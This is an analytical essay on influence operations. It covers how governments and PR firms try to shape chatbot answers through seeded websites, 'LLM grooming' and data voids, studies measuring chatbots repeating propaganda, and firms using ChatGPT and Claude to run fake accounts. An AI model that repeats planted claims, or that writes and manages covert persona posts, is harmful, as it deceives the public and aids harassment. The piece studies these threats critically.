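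Deleting a sentence from a Wikipedia article now affects more people than the article's readers. Chatbots and AI search summaries both use Wikipedia as a key source, according to the Bureau's original report, quoted in beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*.

### How a chatbot forms an answer

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether Tarrow locked its fire doors. The answer can draw on what the model learned in training and on pages the system finds when the shopper asks.

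During training, a model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. If many documents connect Tarrow with locked doors, the model becomes more likely to make that connection, but it doesn't store a list of those documents.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the question into one or more web searches, selects some of the results and gives passages from them to the model, which writes an answer. A single page can determine the answer if it matches the question well and few others do.

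A page that Tarrow publishes in the morning can affect chatbot answers that afternoon if the search system has found it. If Tarrow deletes the page, its influence usually ends soon afterwards. The page can also have an effect through training, but only if a developer collects it, keeps it after filtering and trains a new model on it, which can take months. Deleting the page after training does not change the model. One page among billions will rarely have much effect on training, so repetition matters more.

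Governments that control their national press have a large advantage in influencing chatbots through training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies, including searches of open training data, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial chatbots. Models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) notes that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A reputation firm could not easily copy this advantage, because it comes from the output of whole national media systems.

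The researchers ran their audits in 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later gave current models the first half of phrases from state media, and the models completed them at substantially higher rates than the older models had. This shows better recall of the phrases, but not necessarily a bias in favour of them.

Developers can remove some propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions and sites blacklisted as disinformation sources. Such filtering does not cover pages that a chatbot retrieves later.

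### Tracking chatbot answers about a brand

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing online material so that AI chatbots and AI search describe a client favourably. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) counts more than 50 companies selling this service and cites a forecast that client spending on it will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034, though the forecast does not show whether GEO works.

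Companies usually start with a tracking product. Tarrow would enter its name, its competitors and questions that customers might ask, such as "Which canned soup is best?" or "Is Tarrow a safe employer?" The software puts these questions to several chatbots on a schedule. It records whether each answer mentions Tarrow, whether its tone is favourable and which pages it cites. A dashboard shows how these results change and how Tarrow compares with its competitors.

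Chatbot answers are difficult to manage partly because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers at GDI, a group that studies disinformation, asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. The answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as a fact.

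Suppose 30 of 100 answers about Tarrow mention the locked doors this month. The 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.09

The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 21% to 39%. If next month's figure is 24%, an agency could credit its work for a drop that was only chance.

Citations can also give an incomplete list of a chatbot's sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. The results also depend heavily on which questions are asked. If every question is about flavour, Tarrow's dashboard will look good because it will miss criticism on other subjects.

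### What tests of optimisation show

Most GEO methods are ordinary. A client can allow AI companies' crawlers to read its pages, answer likely questions in plain sentences, add figures and sources, and get other sites to repeat the information. Tarrow could do all of this honestly with an inspection report that gives the date, the number of doors and the inspector's name. A deceptive client can use the same methods with invented figures and sites it created itself.

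The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on deceptive material in 2026. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from five AI models, an average of 12 per narrative from each model. Miller, who led the research, reports that 16.6% of the answers served the foundation's purpose and another 30.9% engaged with its claims without warning about the source. About 52% directly refuted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

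The answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links to a group of sites that reinforced each other. Demos also found that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and that the writing was full of statistics and seldom hedged. Miller treats this as evidence that the operation set up its pages for machines to read.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Many ordinary sites also place no limits on crawlers, so the 98% figure needs a comparison with them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, accepts that chatbots went along with the made-up stories about one time in six. But it objects that the questions were leading and disputes that Russia deliberately rigged the sites for AI. The study also can't separate the effect of the writing style from the lack of other pages on such obscure claims.

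For a better test of optimisation, Tarrow could pick 50 of its 100 soups at random, rewrite their product pages using GEO methods and leave the other 50 alone. If chatbots then cited the rewritten pages more often than the others, the rewriting probably helped. Rewriting all 100 and comparing citations before and after wouldn't show this, because the chatbots might have changed in the meantime.

In a small comparison, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only 1 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim being tested hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but it shows why a client shouldn't treat citations as a measure of what users read, because the same claim may reach the chatbot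 from another site.

### Clock Tower X and "GPT framing"

People who do publicity work in the United States for a foreign government generally must register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. One set of these filings shows that a government paid for an attempt to influence chatbot answers.

Clock Tower X registered on 18 September 2025 for work on behalf of Israel. Brad Parscale, digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, heads it. Sludge (2025) valued the contract, which ran through the public relations firm Havas, at $6 million until the end of the year. Sludge (2026) reported that a December update raised the value to $9 million.

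Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the contract's stated aim, a national campaign "to combat antisemitism". The contract required the firm, Clock Tower, to tailor at least 80% of the content to Gen Z audiences, aim for 50 million impressions (displays of an item on a screen) a month, and create "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes reports that Clock Tower would use a search optimisation tool called MarketBrewAI.

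The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that Parscale confirmed he was using front websites to manipulate search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He also stressed that he had carried out the contract openly. He did disclose it in a Justice Department filing, which sets the work apart from Eliminalia's, but someone who reads a chatbot's summary of one of these sites is unlikely to check that filing.

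In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson counted roughly 100 later filings, which reveal more about the work. The Intercept (2026) reported that millions of dollars went to firms including SparkFire, an AI chatbot company running a mass texting campaign. Parscale also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on advertisements with a subsidiary of Salem Media Group, where he is an executive. At least part of the money paid for conventional publicity. Sludge found content that presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979.

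None of this shows that any chatbot changed its answers. The contract's measure of Clock Tower's success is "sentiment movement" among the people its content reaches, which advertisements could produce without affecting ChatGPT. A proper evaluation would need answers to the same questions from before and after the websites appeared, and a record of which pages the chatbots retrieved. The models have changed since September 2025, so the earlier answers would be hard to reconstruct unless someone saved them then.

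### The Pravda network dispute

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites directly; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

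NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, put each claim to each chatbot with three prompts, one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true and one designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

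*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower figure the following month. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, running the set four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

The researchers attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Leaving out the broad questions raises the citation rate from 8% to nearly 11%.

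Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. It may have picked up the claims elsewhere or made a mistake, so the number of false answers doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence.

### Why the rates differ

Two later tests gave different results again.

| Test | What researchers asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
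| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three ways, to 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions to 4 chatbots, eight times each | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, two ways, to 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% of 180 answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | False or contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage, to 2 models | Repeating the claim, even to doubt it | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each |

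The wording of the question explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that the Ukrainian president had banned Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easy answer. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written as if by a propagandist. Suppose chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malicious ones. The average across the three types would be 33%, but people asking neutral questions would see the claim in only 10% of answers.

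The results also depend on how answers are scored. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution. GDI's 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said that no independent source had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

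Even NewsGuard's own figures on Pravda claims are not directly comparable. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24%, which includes failures to respond. The March figure of 34% excludes them and would have been 52% with them included. If the questions were equally hard, the improvement was therefore much larger than the drop from 34% to 24%.

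Other studies examine which sources chatbots cite or make available. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by the think tank FDD that 57% of chatbot responses about global conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covers a test of whether chatbots give users access to outlets that the EU has sanctioned. A chatbot can cite a state news agency to report what a government claims, so neither result shows how often users get a false answer.

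Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that NewsGuard's 33% figure overstates what ordinary users see. But their own test has only 13 questions, all in English, and repeating each one 32 times doesn't make the sample more representative. Their 5% figure is therefore no better than NewsGuard's as an estimate for chatbots in general. Calculating that rate requires knowing what people ask chatbots, and the AI companies hold that information.

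NPR and NewsGuard's test is probably the most useful for a reader deciding where to look something up, because it included ordinary search engines. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Even so, search engines failed to challenge false claims more often than chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results also failed more often than chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context.

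### When reliable sources are missing

The data-void explanation only partly exonerates the Pravda network. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, even if, as Alyukov and colleagues argue, one trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects rather than copy everything. A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, such as the capture of Volnoye, which mainstream newspapers hadn't reported because it hadn't happened.

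New stories have the same weakness until reporters cover them. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers after entering the training data, according to findings that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, described to NPR.

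Chatbots may also be unable to use good reporting that exists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) notes that AI companies that respect the BBC's restrictions may find its articles harder to retrieve than less protected sources. Tarrow could benefit without doing anything. If the only reporter who interviewed the night shift works for a local paper that blocks AI crawlers, a shopper who asks a chatbot about the fire doors may get an answer based mainly on Tarrow's own website.

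## How monitoring firms run fake grassroots campaigns

Tarrow Foods, the invented soup maker, could also pay people to pose as satisfied customers. An agency that already monitors the boycott would be well placed to run them, because it has much of the information needed for a covert influence operation, which is a campaign to shape opinion without revealing its sponsor. The agency's list of influential accounts shows whom to answer, befriend or harass. Its hourly post count shows when the story about the locked doors is starting to spread, so the fake customers can post before reporters cover it. The agency can then use the same dashboard to see which comments drew replies and write more like them.

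The agency would still need accounts and posts to publish from them. Language models now write the posts cheaply, but convincing accounts are harder to build, and even a convincing one may have no audience.

### China's public opinion industry

Companies in China sell monitoring together with the means to respond, and the industry grew by serving local officials. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) explains that the Chinese Communist Party treats a surge of online anger as a threat to its rule, and one that gets out of control can damage an official's career. GoLaxy, a Beijing company, was selling a monitoring system by 2009. Its advertising cited the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder made infants ill, as a crisis that clients would want to catch early.

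In 2016 a central government directive made official bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying monitoring routinely. These buyers need the service all year, even when they face no public anger.

No single company dominates the market. Publicly traded firms such as TRS compete with spin-offs from research institutes and with companies linked to People's Daily, Xinhua and other official media. Ohlberg suggests some buyers may prefer the companies linked to official media because they are close to the central authorities. Procurement records show agencies hiring many suppliers, often local ones.

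Officials can respond to criticism on Chinese platforms by having it censored or by sending in commenters. People call these commenters the "50-Cent Party", after a fee they supposedly earn for each post, though many are government employees or volunteers. The Communist Youth League alone has a network of 20 million part-time volunteers.

Software now manages much of this work. "Army Dog" lets an administrator assign tasks and talking points, set the time and place of comments, and track each commenter's activity. A rival product from Beijing Wisdom Star also evaluates commenters' performance. One weakness of these systems is that a commenter can complete every task without persuading anyone.

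The same suppliers increasingly work on foreign platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use those platforms. Ohlberg found that even authorities in small cities with little foreign contact want suppliers to watch Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts there. The authorities generally can't censor those platforms, so they are left with posting comments. Few skilled staff write foreign languages well enough to do this, but language models could ease the shortage. The company behind the data-centre campaign that OpenAI exposed was probably one of these suppliers.

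### Inside the GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to files in Mandarin. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he pasted parts of them into a language model to identify them. They were 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. An employee unhappy about pay and conditions had apparently leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

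GoLaxy grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and has nearly 1,000 employees. The documents include plans, client reports and a pitch for its "GoPro" propaganda system. They describe a process that begins like ordinary media monitoring.

GoLaxy collects tens of millions of items, including 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million X posts and 10,000 Facebook posts. Even if the X figure is also daily, it is under 1% of the 500 million posts a day that Cision claims for Brandwatch. With so few Facebook posts, GoLaxy could easily have missed most of what people there were discussing.

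GoLaxy's data collection on Taiwan went well beyond social media. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the files, and The Online Citizen reported its findings in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy held about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, along with data on 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. One of its weekly reports covered 634,448 online items from late November 2023, about six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, and tracked when media attention to each candidate spiked.

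GoLaxy used this material to build profiles. Its files on 170 Taiwanese politicians listed their party, career, home, education and religion. Each party's entry had a field for its "attitude toward China", and users could ask which politicians led campaigns against China in a particular area. For Hong Kong, the company claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors and just over 100 opinion leaders.

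Another project would sort the people named in a set of at least 50,000 news articles into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures, with at least 1,000 in each group. These quotas could force analysts to mislabel people. If only 600 people in the articles were undecided about China, an analyst would have to put another 400 in the swing group to meet the target.

GoLaxy also planned at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English, using text, pictures, sound and video. Goldstein told The Record that ten years ago he would have sorted an audience into broad groups using 10 or 20 variables, such as region and income. Now, he said, a persona can "in theory" be tailored to one person.

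AI tools would produce the posts and could rewrite a draft in several styles for different audiences. Operators would use a central dashboard to publish and repost them from hundreds of fake accounts. The monitoring system would track how much attention each narrative was getting and how people felt about it, so operators could see what happened after a batch of posts. Like Tarrow's agency, they couldn't tell from this whether their posts had caused a change.

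### The files on Americans

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The New York Times instead reports 117 current and former members of Congress. It found only Republicans named, but thought GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too. The company also tracked 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

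Doublethink Lab instead describes a dashboard for US elections with data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting seats. The dashboard covered more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. The two accounts may describe different files, but 117 appears in both, so someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. Anyone who reads Chinese can now check the archive.

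The documents don't show how detailed the files are or what GoLaxy did with them. Private details, or notes on what might sway each person, would be much more worrying than a list of politicians' names, parties and views on Taiwan, which any embassy might keep.

GoLaxy denies most of this. It told the Times that its products relied mainly on open-source data, that it didn't specially collect data on US officials, and that it was independent of government. It also denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. But after the Times contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Its own client list includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. Former US officials also told the Times that American intelligence had confirmed the company's work for Chinese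 intelligence and internal security agencies.

The denial is therefore weak on GoLaxy's ties to the state but more credible on the bot network, because outsiders have found few of the network's accounts.

### What outsiders could confirm

| Activity | What the documents describe | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Hundreds, run from one dashboard | Doublethink Lab confidently linked four to GoLaxy |
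| Hong Kong, 2020 | Posts that played down opposition to the national security law | No measure of their effect |
| Pandemic | Fake Facebook accounts that spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policy | Public opposition still forced China to drop the policy |
| Taiwan, 2023 | Recommended messages for exploiting political divisions | Unclear whether GoPro wrote or spread any |
| United States | Files on politicians, journalists and influencers | Former officials saw no evidence of a campaign |

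Doublethink Lab linked the four accounts to GoLaxy partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and people still ran most of the industry's products with help from software.

The documents mention a shortage of money and trouble creating personas on Facebook. Western platforms had become better at spotting accounts that behaved alike, so GoLaxy tried to make each of its accounts behave like a separate person. That makes the accounts harder to catch, but the extra work limits how many a company can run.

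News reports sometimes confused plans with actual activity. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes GoLaxy creating personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model and allegedly using those personas before the 2024 Taiwanese election. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the vote, so GoLaxy can't have used it for that election. Axios did say that it couldn't verify the documents, which were not yet public.

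The evidence supports the claim that a company with military and political clients had built a large monitoring system, run some fake accounts and planned many more. This is narrower than the claim in Goldstein and Benson's essay for the Times, which called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated". Outsiders may have missed other fake accounts, since good ones are the hardest to find, but a sales pitch is poor evidence that they exist.

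### China's "cyber special operations"

Chinese police also run such campaigns themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly Chinese models that they ran on their own computers.

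In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online, but almost nobody had looked at them. The campaign's most popular YouTube video had four views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

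The attacks on dissidents may have done much more harm. The user described over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. They also claimed to have provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that accounts impersonating him appeared in search results. According to the user, operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, who was apparently in America, that their public statements had broken the law.

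These tactics depend heavily on profiling, because operators need to know whom to frighten and who their targets' relatives are. They don't need a wide audience, since a fake gravestone seen only by Jie's family and friends could still have the intended effect.

A year earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had identified an operation that may have supplied this kind of monitoring, according to an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH. The operators claimed that their tool monitored social media and sent real-time reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services. They used OpenAI's models to debug code and to write descriptions suitable for a sales pitch. The debugging shows that someone was building software, but it doesn't confirm that security services received the reports.

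### Sellers in other countries

The best-known seller of covert campaigns was Team Jorge, an Israeli group. Forbidden Stories, the non-profit that had obtained the Eliminalia files, and its partners exposed the group in February 2023. Three reporters had posed as consultants for a client who wanted to delay an election in Africa. Tal Hanan, who led the group, showed them software called AIMS that controlled more than 30,000 personas with accounts on several platforms. He quoted between €6 million and €15 million to interfere in an election.

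Hanan said the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27 of them. A consultant who works mainly for candidates already ahead in the polls could have the same record without changing any votes, so it doesn't show that the group influenced the results. The journalists did trace accounts from the software to campaigns in about 20 countries, mostly about commercial disputes. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

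Operators of fake accounts have since begun using language models to make some decisions that people used to make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. It had clients in several countries, all outside the United States, and promoted different political views for each client. The service used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write comments in the appropriate language and to decide whether an account should like, share, answer or ignore a real person's post. It promoted moderate views over a long period and didn't try to go viral. Its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but that figure doesn't show how many people replied or were persuaded.

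Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT for nearly every stage of a small campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The model analysed posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and suggested themes for replies. It then wrote large batches of comments, usually ten words or fewer, that praised him or mocked the vice-president. The company also used it to write pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably to show the current client and attract new ones. Some of the other material was ordinary commercial marketing.

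A seller can also present itself as a defence against fake accounts while running its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links a platform aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform, which looked like a product for countering disinformation, managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, ran an invented news outlet called Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

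The company's operators used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages about race, religion and royalty for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Because the company ran fake accounts itself, it would have had a conflict of interest if the regulator had hired it to find them.

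Other campaigns benefit an identifiable party, but no one has proven who commissioned them. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, describes a network of more than 400 apparent fake accounts. They have posted thousands of times over the past year, usually siding with the chipmaker Nvidia in disputes over selling advanced AI chips to China. Dozens of them sent a total of more than 100 replies to Chris McGuire, a former US official who wants tighter limits on those sales. The network also supports a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which suggests it works for more than one client.

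Model Republic traces the accounts to an Israeli operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to identify their source. The posts helped Nvidia, but that doesn't show it paid for them, since investors, resellers and others also gain from chip exports. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) notes that Meta had earlier linked 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts to an Israeli firm called STOIC.

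More firms are likely to start selling fake grassroots campaigns. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at Alethea, told Axios that generative AI had cut costs enough for "a lot more firms" to offer such services. Alethea sells protection against these campaigns, so it benefits if clients believe this, but the cases in Istanbul and Manila support the claim.

### How many people see the posts?

The number of posts says little about the size of the audience.

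| Campaign | What the operators produced | What response investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese "cyber special operations" unit | More than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts got more than 300 shares or comments |
| Comm&Sense | Thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook | No more than nine likes, shares or replies for any comment found, and usually none |
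| The service that used Claude | More than 100 personas | Nothing went viral |
| The platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a news site | No evidence that real communities picked up the material |

Fewer than 0.3% of the Chinese unit's posts received more than 300 shares or comments, and some of those responses may have come from its own accounts. Comm&Sense wanted to swamp the comment sections of news stories. It wrote several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but the post received about 23,000, so the company probably wrote only a few per cent of them.

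Good writing alone doesn't give a campaign an audience. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a case involving Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user connected with Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found that different accounts had posted six of them. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57. The tweets differed in wording, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but follower counts are a much more likely explanation for the gap than style.

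A covert campaign can reach an audience by using an account that already has one or by persuading a real influencer to help. The operators behind the Takaichi campaign claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR that the operations his team studied in 2025 generally hadn't gained more engagement by using AI.

### Do covert campaigns change minds?

The best evidence on attitudes comes from a 2023 study in Nature Communications of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posed as ordinary Americans during the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady, Joshua Tucker and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, then checked which posts from the agency and other foreign influence accounts could have appeared in each person's feed.

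One percent of participants received 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, participants' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

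This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter, but it doesn't rule out a small one. An ordinary poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, while the candidates were less than one point apart in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Asking the same people twice makes a study more precise, but probably not precise enough to detect a shift of that size. The study also left out Facebook and Instagram and didn't test the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats, which newspapers covered for weeks.

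A survey of voters also can't measure harm to the people a campaign attacks. If thousands of Americans see an insult aimed at McGuire and ignore it, public opinion doesn't change, but McGuire might still post less. Chinese police claimed in their reports that some dissidents had become less active or given up under harassment. OpenAI couldn't prove this, and found that several targeted accounts were still posting.

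### Why contractors overstate their success

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, ran the Doppelganger campaign, which copied the websites of Western newspapers and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. The agency's work also began with monitoring. According to an FBI affidavit that the US Justice Department released in September 2024, the company kept a list of more than 2,800 influential people on social media in 81 countries.

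That month, Delfi, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and other European outlets reported on a leak of the agency's internal files. In them, the agency counted 33.9 million comments it had posted in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The total includes comments whether or not anyone read them, so it mostly shows that the agency had software for posting them.

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files for his 2024 article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*. He concluded that the company exaggerated its results to its backers in the Russian government and cited alarmed Western coverage as proof of success. A newspaper that called Doppelganger a grave threat could therefore help the company keep its budget. Investigators can partly avoid this by reporting how many people a campaign reached, as OpenAI did.

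A covert contractor can exaggerate its results more easily than an ordinary advertising agency can. The client usually can't ask outside auditors to examine the work without revealing that it exists. The official who ordered the campaign may also want to tell a superior that it went well, and has little reason to question favorable results. GoLaxy claimed in its pitch that its system had "already produced certain political effects", without saying what they were.

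The contractor may even create the figures it reports. On the platform aimed at Malaysia, users could choose how many artificial views each target would get. Someone requested a million for Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account, though this doesn't show that he knew about it. A dashboard that counted those views would make the campaign appear to be working as planned.

Some internal reports include poor results. The Chinese police user recorded that fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts had drawn a sizeable response. Officials may accept such results because they also reward staff for effort. In 2025 OpenAI found another group of Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own campaign, with timelines and account maintenance tasks.

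The contractor has little reason to suggest surveying people who did and didn't see the campaign, because the survey would most likely find no measurable difference between them. If Tarrow hired fake customers, it could expect a monthly report full of friendly comments about soup. The reporter who covered the fire would also have grounds for a second story about the fake customers.

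## Effects on free speech and the legal limits on monitoring

Suppose a packer at Tarrow Foods, the invented soup maker, could confirm that managers locked the fire doors, but says nothing because she hears that the company keeps files on its critics. This is a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear surveillance or punishment. Monitoring software can't detect it because it counts only the posts people write.

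### Does monitoring silence people?

Researchers can sometimes measure a chilling effect when people suddenly learn about surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared page views of 48 Wikipedia articles over 32 months, before and after the news. The articles, on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, matched terms on a list that Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

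Views of the terrorism-related articles fell immediately by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and their earlier upward trend ended. Comparison articles on other subjects showed no similar break. This is better evidence than a survey because it records what people did. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and reading an article is different from posting an opinion.

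Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment *Under Surveillance* (2016) came closer to measuring speech. She asked 255 people whether they would like, share or comment on a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State. Some of them, chosen at random, had first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought surveillance was justified and whether they believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The sample was small, and participants only said what they would do.

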